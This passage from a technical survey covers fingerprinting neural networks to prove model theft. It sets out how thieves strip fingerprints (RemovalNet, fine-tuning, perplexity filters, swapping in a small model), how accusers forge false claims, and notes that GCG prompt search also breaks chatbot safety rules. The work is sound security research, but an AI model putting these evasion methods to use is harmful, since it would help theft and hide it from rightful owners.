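| Skin lesions | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| Faces, gender | 97.7% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Faces, smiling | 92.5% | 90.7% | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet | 71.1% | 69.4% | not tested | 64.6% |

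The losses range from less than 0.5 to about 4.5 percentage points. They are averages over ten attempts, and some attempts went much worse. On the gender task with the owner's data, the standard deviation was 5.9 points.

Yao and colleagues tested the copies against DeepJudge, ZestOfLIME, ModelDiff and IPGuard. For each scheme they set the threshold at the independent model that most resembled the protected one. These are the CIFAR-10 results when the thief had part of the owner's data:

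| Scheme and measure | Fine-tuned copy | After RemovalNet | Independent models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJudge, distance between layer outputs | 0.01 | 12.62 | 10.72 | 6.49 |
| DeepJudge, distance between active neurons | 0.04 | 5.11 | 4.99 | 2.95 |
| ZestOfLIME, distance | 0.76 | 115.86 | 90.76 | 75.12 |
| ModelDiff, similarity | 0.998 | 0.321 | 0.325 | 0.450 |
| IPGuard, matching rate | 0.885 | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

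After the attack, the copy was on the same side of the threshold as the independent models on every measure. Results on the other tasks were nearly the same. The clearest exception was the smiling task with similar data, where the ZestOfLIME distance was 21.6, below the threshold of 23.9, so it would still have identified the copy. On the gender task, one of DeepJudge's distances was almost equal to its threshold.

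The verifier in these tests had white-box access, so it could examine the weights and internal values of both models. An owner testing a public service has far less access, so the attack worked even under conditions that favour the owner, such as a court-ordered inspection. However, none of the four schemes compares the weights themselves. The attack takes only 1,000 training steps and may leave many weights close to the originals, so an expert with both files might still find the resemblance by comparing the weights.

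Yao and colleagues also tested whether DeepJudge's robustness distance could detect traces of the removal. On adversarial examples made with one common attack, the protected model was right 50.1% of the time, the altered copy 42.2% and independent models 41.9%, so the copy again looked like an independent model.

The RemovalNet experiments did not include conferrable examples or universal perturbations, and AnaFP and IrisFP were published later. An owner could add a few RemovalNet copies to the local models that these methods use, as Geng and colleagues did with adversarially trained models. It is an open question whether any queries would then survive.

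### Training against recognised queries

RemovalNet works without access to the queries. A thief who has recognised and stored them can use a simpler method, which is to train the copy to change its answer to each one. A hundred queries are few compared with the tens of thousands of pictures in a typical training set, so the copy can probably learn them as exceptions with little loss of accuracy. Frontier stitching relies on the same flexibility to embed a watermark by bending the boundary around chosen pictures.

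But a copy that has forgotten 100 inputs may still have the same boundary elsewhere. If the owner returns with 100 new queries made from other photographs, the copy may still answer them as the protected model does. This probably depends on how much the old and new queries have in common. In the method by Peng and colleagues, every altered picture carries the same universal pattern, so a copy that learns to ignore it on some pictures would probably ignore it on others. Alterations computed separately for each photograph have less in common, so learning to ignore some of them would probably have less effect on the rest.

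Few published experiments measure what happens after queries leak, and the most direct ones concern language models. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) covers fingerprints that an owner has trained into a language model, which makes them closer to watermarks. It notes that targeted fine-tuning easily removes the fingerprints a thief knows, but fine-tuning until all the unknown ones are gone makes the model perform much worse.

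Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. Their fingerprint compares how two language models' internal representations of a text change from layer to layer, so the verifier needs access to the suspect model's internals. A similarity above 0.5 counts as evidence of copying. The thief knew the whole method but not the owner's 200 test texts, so the thief chose 200 texts from another collection and fine-tuned two models to lower the similarity on those.

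The similarity quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the thief's texts but stayed above 0.5 throughout on the owner's. Making the attack stronger soon stopped helping and increasingly damaged the models. Test inputs in this method therefore keep working if they stay secret but are nearly useless if a thief knows them. The result may not carry over to image classifiers, where the test uses only the model's answers.

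*FIT-Print* (2025) provides related evidence for image classifiers. The owner registers a signature, which is a sequence of bits, and prepares inputs for which the protected model's answers reproduce it. A suspect model counts as derived from the protected one if it gets fewer than 22.7% of the bits wrong. In one version of the method, a stolen copy got 4.7% wrong. When a thief invented a different signature and trained the copy to produce it on newly made inputs, the error rose only to 5.1%. When a thief knew the registered signature and trained the copy to avoid it, the error rose to 14.9%, still below the threshold. Neither thief had the owner's inputs, so these tests support keeping the inputs secret but don't measure how much damage a leak would do.

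*iSeal* (2025) considers a thief who sees a single fingerprint query and its answer in court and passes them to another thief, who then trains a stolen language model to forget them. The paper reports that, in other schemes, forgetting this one pair can disable the entire fingerprint without reducing the model's performance. It proposes a scheme in which the remaining queries keep working.

### Keeping queries in reserve

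An owner can prepare for leaks by making several sets of queries and using each set only once. Boundary queries are quick to make. IPGuard made 100 of them in 38 seconds on CIFAR-10, so an hour would be enough for more than 90 sets. Natural mistakes run out sooner, since a classifier that gets 500 test pictures wrong provides only five sets of 100.

The method by Sano and colleagues needs no stored queries, because the owner can make a new one from any picture when needed. They consider the limited number of prepared queries a major weakness of earlier methods, but they did not test their own method on fine-tuned copies.

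Guessing a secret query is practically impossible if the thief has to hit it exactly. *RAFP* (2025) makes this calculation for a language model. If the model's vocabulary has $V$ entries and each of the owner's $m$ secret prompts consists of $L$ of them, a thief who retrains the model on $N$ random prompts erases all the secret ones with a probability of

$$\left(\frac{N}{V^L}\right)^m$$

For a 1% chance of success, the thief would need about 10¹⁰⁵ prompts. However, the formula assumes that training on one prompt never affects the answer to another. Networks do generalise from their training examples, which is why adversarial training removes fingerprints.

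An owner's reserve queries must also not share a pattern that a thief could learn. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that language models with embedded secret prompts and answers produced some of those answers unusually often, even without a secret prompt. A thief can find these answers by comparing the model with another one. If several prompts share an answer, finding it helps expose all of them, including those the owner has never used.

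No reserve protects against a change that moves the boundary around most pictures at once, but the owner can then combine different kinds of fingerprint. For instance, adversarial training from scratch defeats conferrable examples, but in tests by Godinot and colleagues, natural mistakes still exposed most of the models extracted that way. Combining tests can also lead to more false accusations. If each of two tests wrongly flags 5% of independent models and the owner acts on either result, the owner will accuse up to 10% of honest competitors. RemovalNet also shows that one attack can defeat several schemes at once.

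### When removal is worth the cost

A thief who wants to make money compares the cost of stealing with the cost of training honestly. Theft pays only if

$$S + R + Q + F < H$$

where $S$ is the cost of stealing the model, $R$ the cost of removing the fingerprint, $Q$ the income lost because the altered model is worse, $F$ the expected penalty if the owner still proves the theft, and $H$ the cost of collecting data and training a model honestly. A fingerprint can therefore be useful even if a thief is able to remove it, as long as removal makes the left side larger than $H$.

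Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TTS-Guard*, measured $R$ and the loss of quality for models that read text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording. The owner's query is a recording of one speaker, altered so that the protected model answers in a voice more like a second speaker's. The thief knows the scheme and trains the copy away from the second voice. The table gives the computing time on one type of graphics card, the share of queries that still work, and the quality of the speech on a scale from 1 to 5:

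| Attack | Computing time | Queries that work | Speech quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 96% | 4.10 |
| Very light fine-tuning | 8 hours | 88% | 4.02 |
| Light fine-tuning | 22 hours | 80% | 3.86 |
| Medium fine-tuning | 55 hours | 68% | 3.61 |
| Heavy fine-tuning | 110 hours | 55% | 3.32 |
| Heavy fine-tuning and lower precision | over 200 hours | 46% | 3.01 |

Yue and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that removing a fingerprint is possible but not worthwhile. They reason that only the last attack pushes the success rate below 50%, which they treat as chance, and that this attack takes about as much training as a new model. But their standard test sends 20 queries and needs at least 14 successes to identify a copy. If the queries are independent, a copy with a success rate of 68% passes as unrelated about 47% of the time, and one with a rate of 55% about 87% of the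 time. A thief can therefore have a good chance of escaping detection with a quarter to a half of the training an honest model needs, although the copy's speech will be noticeably worse.

The owner can respond by sending more queries. With 100 queries and the same 5% limit on false alarms, the test would catch about 98% of the copies with a success rate of 68%, but only about a quarter of those with a success rate of 55%.

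Yao and colleagues compared RemovalNet with a known extraction attack on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, extraction needed 6,000 to 8,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that RemovalNet reached in 1,000, and on the smiling task it needed 2,000 to 3,000. They estimated that RemovalNet uses 50% to 85% less computation. The real reduction is probably smaller, because each RemovalNet step also includes a search for a new internal description. The comparison also leaves out the effort of obtaining the model's weights, which RemovalNet needs and extraction does not.

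A thief who uses adversarial training to train a new network from scratch saves only the cost of labels. The training takes more computing time than ordinary training because the thief has to alter the pictures repeatedly.

Data can therefore matter more than computing time. On CIFAR-10, which anyone can download, the RemovalNet copies were hardly more accurate than independently trained models, so a thief with the full dataset would gain almost nothing by stealing a model. Medical images are different because specialists have to label them. The independent skin-lesion models were trained on about 10,000 labelled images, while RemovalNet could work with 750 and took its labels from the stolen model.

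## Can a fingerprint accuse the wrong model?

An independent model can match a fingerprint through honest error or fraud. In an honest error, the two models are more alike than the owner expected, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same images. In a fraud, the accuser prepares queries that many models answer alike, so almost anyone's model will match.

### How certain is a high matching rate?

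Godinot and colleagues note that owners need a pool of models unrelated to the protected one to set the threshold. The pool is often small. In tests by Lukas and colleagues, five independent models matched the protected one on 42% of the faintest conferrable queries, below the 63% threshold.

Suppose an independent model has a 0.42 probability of matching on each of 100 queries, regardless of whether it matches on the others. The expected number of matches is 42, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.42 \times 0.58} \approx 4.9$. The threshold of 63 is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and an independent model would reach it by chance about once in 50,000 tries.

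The real risk is much higher, partly because independent models differ in how closely they resemble the protected one. If half of them match a query with probability 0.32 and half with probability 0.52, the average is still 0.42. But a model from the second half reaches 63 matches about 1.8% of the time, so the overall false alarm rate is about one in 110. Differences this large are realistic, since the independent models in Lukas and colleagues' ImageNet32 experiment matched on 34% to 61% of the queries.

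The answers are also not separate coin tosses. A model that mistakes one altered cat for a dog is more likely to do the same with the next. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* measured this kind of dependence in image classifiers: the 2023 paper found that models with many features in common also make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. If any two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number of matches on $n$ queries becomes

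$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}$$

where $p$ is the matching probability. Even a correlation of 0.05 raises it from 4.9 to 12. The threshold is then only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and roughly 4% of independent models would reach it. Sending more queries hardly helps, because the standard deviation of the matching rate never falls below 11 percentage points at this correlation.

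An owner can avoid the coin-toss assumption by setting the threshold just above the highest score in the pool. If the suspect is independent and resembles the $n$ models in the pool, its chance of scoring higher than all of them is $1/(n+1)$, or 17% for a pool of five. The owner would need 19 models to lower that chance to 5%, and 99 for 1%.

*FIT-Print* measured false alarms for several schemes on classifiers of flowers and dog breeds. IPGuard wrongly flagged 30.6% of the independent models, SAC 39.6%, ZestOfLIME 7.6% and ModelDiff 4.0%. These rates come from 144 tests on only 48 different models, each compared with three protected models it was not derived from. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms at the risk of missing more extracted models, and IPGuard already missed half of those.

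### Innocent reasons for a match

Two companies working on the same narrow problem may well train on similar data, perhaps bought from the same vendor. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied how such overlap affects dataset inference, a fingerprinting method that looks for traces of the owner's private training data in a suspect model. The method estimates how far pictures lie from the suspect model's decision boundary, and concludes that the model is stolen if the distances for the owner's private pictures differ clearly from those for public pictures.

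In one experiment, researchers randomly split the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 into two halves, trained the protected model on one half and an independent model on the other, and ran the test with ten private pictures. The test flagged the independent model with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model treated private and public pictures alike. Using more private pictures strengthened the false result. Neither more varied training data nor a larger network for judging the distances fixed the problem.

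The original evaluation of dataset inference did not reveal this problem because its independent model was trained on the same public pictures that the owner used to set up the test. Szyller and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, networks trained on separate samples from one source tend to have similar distances to the boundary. A tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence that the suspect model responds differently to the two sets of pictures, but it is not the probability that the model is independent.

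Shared mistakes can also mislead an owner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. An owner who sets a threshold using older, weaker models may therefore underestimate how often an accurate competing model will match the fingerprint.

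Models can agree even more closely when they were built from the same published network. Many developers start from such a network and train it further, so two models can inherit parts of the same decision boundary although neither developer copied from the other. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, two Llama models, one of them a vision model built on a related language model, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Such high agreement suggests a common origin, but it doesn't show what that origin is or whether anyone broke a rule.

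An owner whose model has a public ancestor should therefore include other descendants of that ancestor in the pool. If those descendants also match the owner's model on a query, that query identifies the family rather than the owner's model.

### Queries made for a false claim

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines what a dishonest accuser can do. In its version of a dispute, the accuser gives a judge a model, a set of queries and the expected labels, and the judge checks whether the suspect model returns enough of those labels. The accuser must also have published a dated commitment, a short code that fixes the model and the queries without revealing them. This stops the accuser from designing queries for a particular suspect model after it appears.

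The commitment does not stop the accuser from preparing queries that work on almost any model. The accuser trains a model and a few independent ones on data similar to the future victim's, then alters pictures until all these models give the same wrong answers. These pictures will probably fool the victim's model too, even if the victim has not trained it yet. This reverses one part of the search for conferrable queries, in which an honest owner looks for pictures on which independent models *disagree* with the protected one.

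Liu and colleagues tested four watermarks and two fingerprints, and compared each result with two thresholds. The mixed threshold is the average score of independent and derived models, and the strict threshold is the lowest score among derived models. The table shows their results for an independent CIFAR-10 model that differed from the accuser's in both design and training data, and for Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces. All figures are percentages. They are matching rates, except for dataset inference, where they measure the size of the difference between private and public pictures.

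| Scheme | CIFAR-10 score | Mixed / strict threshold | Amazon score | Mixed / strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark with unrelated images | 94.3 | 29.0 / 48.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 / 59.0 |
| Watermark entangled with normal data | 69.3 | 32.9 / 64.0 | 68.0 | 2.9 / 2.0 |
| Watermark with ordinary-looking images | 94.3 | 61.5 / 100 | 68.4 | 55.5 / 56.0 |
| Watermark in answers to customers | 69.3 | 38.5 / 76.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 / 45.0 |
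| Conferrable examples | 94.3 | 57.5 / 87.0 | 68.4 | 28.5 / 36.0 |
| Dataset inference | 100 | 81.4 / 72.8 | 99.9 | 14.1 / 8.2 |

Every false claim passed the mixed threshold, including those against Amazon, whose model and training data the accuser did not know. Without the attack, dataset inference had found no sign that Amazon's model was trained on the accuser's data. Liu and colleagues write that only the watermark with ordinary-looking images withstood the attack at the strict threshold, but in this CIFAR-10 test the watermark in answers to customers also withstood it.

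The strict threshold for dataset inference is lower than the mixed one because independent models scored higher than derived ones. This is consistent with the false alarms that Szyller and colleagues found.

The fraud takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, training ten independent models and preparing the queries took just over three hours on one graphics card. The accuser's own model could also be much less accurate than the victim's, since 75% accuracy was enough to beat the mixed thresholds against a model with 86.3%. However, the accuser needed data similar to the victim's, so a model trained on rare private data may be harder to claim.

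Schemes that compare patterns of answers can be fooled in a different way. *FIT-Print* describes an accuser who makes pictures unusually easy, so that all good models classify them correctly with high confidence and give similar patterns of answers. On dog breeds, this reduced the average ModelDiff distance between independent models and the accuser's from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for models that were derived from it. The attack worked less well against its other two targets. ZestOfLIME's distances fell but stayed above the average for derived models, and SAC's barely changed.

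*SELF* (2025) reports a similar attack on HuRef, a fingerprint for language models. The attack found input text that made Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama2-7B, without changing either model.

### Why transfer helps both owners and frauds

A query can expose an extracted model only if the expected answer transfers to a newly trained network, and a false accuser can exploit the same property. A judge who sees only the final matches can't tell whether the suspect model gave the expected answers because it learned from the protected model or because nearly any model would.

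Raising the threshold would reject more false claims but also miss more stolen models. The judge therefore needs to know how the accuser made the queries.

The judge can check a claim by training several independent models and running the queries on them. If the test flags all of these models as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. A determined accuser could extract the judge's models and prepare queries that don't make the test flag them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or making them costly.

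The accuser could also prove cryptographically that the queries came from the prescribed procedure. The proof would have to cover the training of the accuser's model too, because the accuser could otherwise manipulate that model to produce suitable queries. Liu and colleagues think such a proof would require far too much computation.

Having the judge generate the queries is simpler. The owner commits to the model when it is finished, and the judge makes a fingerprint from it only if a dispute arises. Usually there is no dispute, so no fingerprint is needed, and no queries exist beforehand that could leak. This approach does not work for dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data in advance.

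Developers can also protect themselves by making their models harder to fool with altered inputs. Adversarial training reduced the rate at which false claims matched on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. An accuser can respond with larger alterations, but a judge may notice them.

*FIT-Print* restricts the accuser's choice of answers with a registered signature, which can be a small logo. It sets the threshold with the same kind of calculation as frontier stitching, assuming that an independent model gets each bit right or wrong as if by a fair coin toss. For 256 bits, a threshold of 31.6% keeps the chance of a false alarm below one in a billion, although the paper uses a stricter 22.7% elsewhere. The method raised no false alarms in the 144 tests, and adding independent models to the search hardly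 helped a dishonest accuser.

But the coin-toss assumption fails when the service returns only labels. In that setting, independent models got an average of 36.9% of the bits wrong under one version of the method, instead of 50%. At that error rate, about 4% of independent models would fall below the 31.6% threshold and be wrongly identified as copies, even if the bits were independent of one another. No such case occurred in the test, but the one-in-a-billion guarantee no longer holds. The paper also states that it has no formal proof against false claims.

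All these procedures depend on reliable dates. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a dated commitment, and *FIT-Print* notes that the registry it needs does not yet exist. Without dates, an accuser can study the suspect model first and make queries that fool only that model. The judge's independent models would answer differently from the suspect, so the fraudulent queries would look like a highly distinctive fingerprint.

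### Letting a third party set the task

In the 2025 method by Sano and colleagues, a third party picks the picture, the class and the probability, so the accuser cannot choose convenient queries. The owner's alteration to the picture must be almost invisible and leave the top class unchanged.

Suppose the third party supplies a photograph of a cat and asks for a truck probability of 0.20. The owner computes how each pixel affects the cat and truck probabilities in the protected model, then changes the pixels in many small steps. If the truck probability is too low, the next steps give more weight to truck, and if it is too high, they give more weight to cat. The steps become smaller as the probability approaches 0.20. The third party then sends the finished picture to the suspect and calculates the relative error

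$$\frac{|p_{\text{requested}} - p_{\text{returned}}|}{p_{\text{requested}}}$$

An answer of 0.199 gives an error of 0.5%, while an answer of 0.001 gives 99.5%.

Sano and colleagues tested this on published ResNet and VGG classifiers for ImageNet. For each model, they altered 100 random pictures, choosing classes at random and requesting probabilities from 0.10 to 0.40. The error clearly separated exact copies from different models in every pairing, even for two versions of ResNet-50 with the same basic design but different weights. The third party can repeat the task with new pictures, which makes success by luck very unlikely.

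Passing this test shows that the accuser can predict and control the suspect's probabilities, most likely because the accuser has the same model. It does not show who trained the model. A thief with an exact copy could pass the same test against the owner, and so could anyone who has downloaded a public model that the suspect also uses. The accuser therefore also needs a dated commitment or other evidence of who had the model first.

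It also assumes that precise control requires the model's weights. An accuser without them could try to adjust the picture by repeatedly querying the suspect's service and watching the probabilities change. The experiments did not test this, so the third party would be wise to set a short deadline or have the service's query log checked.

The host must also return exact probabilities. Labels alone reveal nothing, because the top class never changes. A host could also soften its probabilities without changing any label. For example, halving every logit would change probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 to about 0.67 and 0.33 (ignoring the other classes), and an exact copy would show an error of about 67%.

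Sano and colleagues expect the method to keep working on slightly retrained or pruned copies, because adversarial alterations often transfer between similar models. Even if it does, allowing for such copies would mean accepting larger errors, so a match would be weaker evidence.

### What a match can prove in a dispute

A match is evidence that two models are related, but how likely theft is after a match also depends on how likely it was beforehand. Suppose an owner screens 200 services, two of which use derived models, with a test that detects 90% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of independent ones. The test will flag about two derived models and ten independent ones, so fewer than one in six flagged services uses a derived model. If other evidence had already made theft as likely as not, a match would raise the probability of theft to about 95%.

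Even a correct match doesn't establish who copied whom or whether the copying was illegal. The suspect's operator may have a licence, or both models may descend from the same public network. The owner can use a dated commitment and training records to show that their model came first. Query logs may show that the suspect's operator collected the model's answers on a large scale, and a court could order an inspection of the suspect's weights and training data.

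Training records need checking too. Liu and colleagues discuss proof-of-learning, in which the owner saves intermediate versions of the model so that a judge can repeat the training. These records can link an owner to one exact model but not to an altered copy. Researchers have also forged them with less computation than the original training required.

A wrongly accused developer can defend themselves with the same kinds of evidence. They can use dated records of the data, the starting network and the training run to explain a match that the judge would otherwise attribute to theft.

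## Does the method work for language models?

Prepared prompts can identify a language model and many of its fine-tuned copies, but a host can usually filter those prompts out easily. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* recounts two disputes over copying from 2024. In one, the team behind Llama3-V, a model that reads pictures and text, had built it from another group's model without proper credit, and withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' answers. In the other, an anonymous user uploaded a model that turned out to be an internal one that a company had shared privately with early customers.

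### From labels to text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Meta's Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Counting matches is harder with text than with labels, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Many services also pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model that gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.95 produces the whole answer only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The host may also add a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before every question, which can change the answers. Because many developers build on the same public model, a match often identifies a family of models rather than one company's product.

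The owner of an image classifier can change pixels by tiny amounts, but a word can only be replaced with a different word. Most fingerprints for text models therefore use a search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which is also used to make chatbots break their safety rules. The owner chooses a response and starts with an arbitrary string of tokens. The search uses gradients to find replacements that should make the response more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Like an image query just past the decision boundary, the finished prompt makes the protected model give an answer that independent models are unlikely to give.

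### ProFLingo and RoFL

ProFLingo, a 2024 scheme, finds prompts that make the protected model answer simple questions wrongly. The owner picks a question, such as "Where does the sun rise?", and a wrong answer, such as "north". A GCG search then finds a string that makes the model answer "north" when the string is placed before the question. The owner repeats this for a list of questions, sends the resulting prompts to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the chosen wrong answers.

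*RoFL* (Tsai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the response from the protected model. The owner first makes a string of random tokens and extends it with tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. The owner then records the model's most likely response, and a GCG search adjusts the string to make that response as likely as possible. Such strings practically never occur in training data, so fine-tuning is unlikely to change the response, and an independent model is unlikely to give the same one.

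To make the prompt more robust, the owner can include a few fine-tuned copies and several system prompts in the search:

$$\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{h} \log p_M(y \mid h, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the recorded response, $h$ is a system prompt and $M$ is one of the models. Like RoFL, the search for conferrable examples uses derived models, but it also penalises matches on independent models. RoFL has no such penalty and relies on the strings being strange, followed by a check on unrelated models.

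Tsai and colleagues made fingerprints for four models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The prompts worked every time on the originals and 93% to 100% of the time on copies that the team had fine-tuned itself. Models that other people had built from Llama 2 7B were harder to recognise. The table shows the share of prompts that drew the expected response:

| Suspect model | ProFLingo | RoFL, original model only | RoFL, with two fine-tuned copies |
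|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Chinese version | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Japanese version | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Spanish version | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Meditron (medicine) | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Orca 2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Three versions trained on human preferences | 30%, 100%, 40% | 20%, 80%, 20% | 40%, 100%, 40% |
| Unrelated: Mistral 7B | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated: a Pythia chat model | 10% | 0% | 0% |
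| Three other unrelated models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without fine-tuned copies in the search, RoFL completely missed five of the nine derived models. Including them allowed it to find all nine and raised its average rate from 18% to 60%, compared with 44% for ProFLingo.

A matching rate of 20% would be weak evidence for a classifier with ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. With RoFL, even one match is good evidence, because the responses can be strings of mixed foreign characters, which an unrelated model is very unlikely to produce by accident. ProFLingo's wrong answers, however, are ordinary words, and two of the five unrelated models gave one of them.

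When a suspect model sampled its answers at random, Tsai and colleagues sent each prompt five times and counted a match if at least one attempt succeeded. Changing the template around the prompt lowered the match rate to between 70% and 100%. Storing each weight in 4 bits lowered it much more, but badly damaged the model's general performance.

A host can also disrupt these prompts by damaging the text slightly. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted 5% of the characters in ProFLingo's prompts for Llama 2 7B, and the matching rate fell from 100% to 26%. Deleting 10% reduced it to 12%. Fine-tuning on three different datasets was less effective, as 74% to 100% of the prompts still worked afterward. A language model can often understand a question with a few missing letters, but the experiment did not measure how much the deletions harmed ordinary answers.

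MergePrint aims to identify a model even after a thief has merged its weights with another model's. It also begins with a GCG search, but then fine-tunes the model to give the chosen responses. Because it alters the weights, it is closer to a watermark than to a fingerprint.

### Multiple-choice answers

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing free text by using multiple-choice questions, so that every valid answer from the suspect model is A, B, C or D. The scheme, TCF, picks an answer to which the protected model assigns a low probability and uses GCG to find added text that makes the protected model choose it.

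TCF measures the strength of this switch with log-odds, $L = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability of the target answer. The log-odds are positive when $q$ is above one half. With $L_0$ for the original question and $L_1$ for the altered one, the margin is

$$\Gamma = \min\{L_1,\, -L_0\}$$

Suppose the protected model gives answer C a probability of 2% before the alteration and 95% after it. Then $L_0 \approx -3.9$ and $L_1 \approx 2.9$, so the margin is 2.9. A large margin requires the answer to be unlikely before the alteration and likely after it. The owner keeps only prompts whose margin exceeds a chosen minimum.

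Wu and colleagues found that very strong alterations also make independent models choose the target more often, so an owner has to stop the search early. This is much the same reason an image query should not lie too far past the boundary.

TCF averaged an AUC of 0.986 across four model families, compared with 0.888 for ProFLingo. It scored 1.0 on three of them, so its score on the fourth was about 0.94. Unlike RoFL's best version, TCF needs no models besides the protected one. But a single match is much weaker evidence than it is with RoFL, because random guessing among four answers produces a match a quarter of the time.

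### Filtering out unnatural prompts

TCF, RoFL and ProFLingo all rely on GCG, which looks for whatever tokens make the response more likely and gives no credit for readable text. The result is often a jumble of word fragments from several languages. A host can measure this with perplexity:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a small language model gives each token of the prompt, based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) reports one comparison in which ordinary prompts had an average perplexity of 76 and a maximum of 805. ProFLingo's prompts ranged from 1,028 to 1,611, so the two groups did not overlap.

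*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* tested how a host could exploit this difference. The host has the stolen weights and knows how each scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts. It refuses any prompt with a suspiciously high perplexity. Measuring perplexity with a small model of about a billion weights was enough to stop practically all prompts from ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, was enough in most cases.

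The filter did not measurably reduce usefulness on four standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, science and factual recall. It also distinguished RoFL's prompts almost perfectly from people's real conversations with chatbots. Tsai and colleagues had left filtering out of their security claims because they expected it to reject legitimate requests. These results suggest that it rarely does, although it might raise more false alarms on a service whose customers paste in computer logs or text that mixes languages.

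The same study attacked seven other schemes, all of which train the fingerprint into the model:

| Schemes | What exposes the fingerprint | Share of fingerprint queries defeated | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | Unnatural prompts | 100% | None measured |
| Five schemes with memorised answers | Fixed answers, usually with unusual confidence | 100% | Mostly 5% to 10% |
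| EditMF, which teaches the model invented facts | The same fact appears in many possible answers | 94% | Very small |
| Domain-specific watermark | Certain word pairs appear too often | 65% | 8% |

The abstract overstates the result when it says that the attacks completely bypass verification for all ten schemes. Even among the five schemes with memorised answers, some of the 100% figures depend on a strict comparison of the responses. When the owner accepted the expected words anywhere in the answer, the attacks defeated about 95% of the queries for Chain & Hash and 90% for FPEdit. For the domain-specific watermark, about a third of the queries still worked, which could be enough to identify the model.

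The study argues that GCG cannot produce natural prompts without making the fingerprint less effective, but another search method might. By contrast, the theorem by Hoque and colleagues sets a limit for every query with excess sensitivity.

### SIF hides the fingerprint in ordinary descriptions

Zhao and colleagues' scheme, SIF, avoids strange prompts by using vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The owner can alter the picture slightly and keep the question unchanged. An earlier scheme, PLA, also does this, but it makes the model give an unrelated answer, such as "CVPR conference" for a picture of a skier. With SIF, the model still gives an ordinary description of the picture, and the fingerprint is in its choice of words.

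The owner starts with a secret key that selects half of the model's vocabulary. Next, the owner has the protected model describe a picture while artificially raising the probability of the selected tokens. This produces a sample description with many of them. The owner then removes the artificial boost and alters the pixels until the picture alone has a similar effect. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{meaning}}$$

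The first penalty is small when the model gives the secret tokens a high probability, and the second is small when its answer stays close to the sample description. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are equal in the experiments.

To help the fingerprint survive later changes to the model, the search also shifts the model's internal values in the direction that would weaken the fingerprint most, and looks for a picture that still works. The search takes about six minutes per query on a fast graphics card.

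To verify a suspect model, the owner counts the secret tokens in its answer. If each of 100 tokens had an independent 50% chance of being on the list, the expected count would be 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 68 would be 3.6 standard deviations above that. Real text doesn't meet these assumptions, so Zhao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each query, high enough that no unrelated model in their calibration exceeded it.

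They also designed an attack to compare the schemes. The host runs a small public model alongside the stolen one. If a prompt looks unnatural or the two models' answers share hardly any words, the host returns the small model's answer. The attack adds about 14% to the computation and affects fewer than 5% of ordinary requests. It completely disabled ProFLingo, but most of SIF's queries still worked.

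The next table gives the matching rates for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two public models with 7 billion weights each. A dash means the paper's comparison doesn't include that rate.

| Change by the host | PLA, LLaVA | SIF, LLaVA | SIF, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model replaces suspicious answers | 7% | 86% | 85% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 79% | 89% | 98% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 40% | 49% | 88% |
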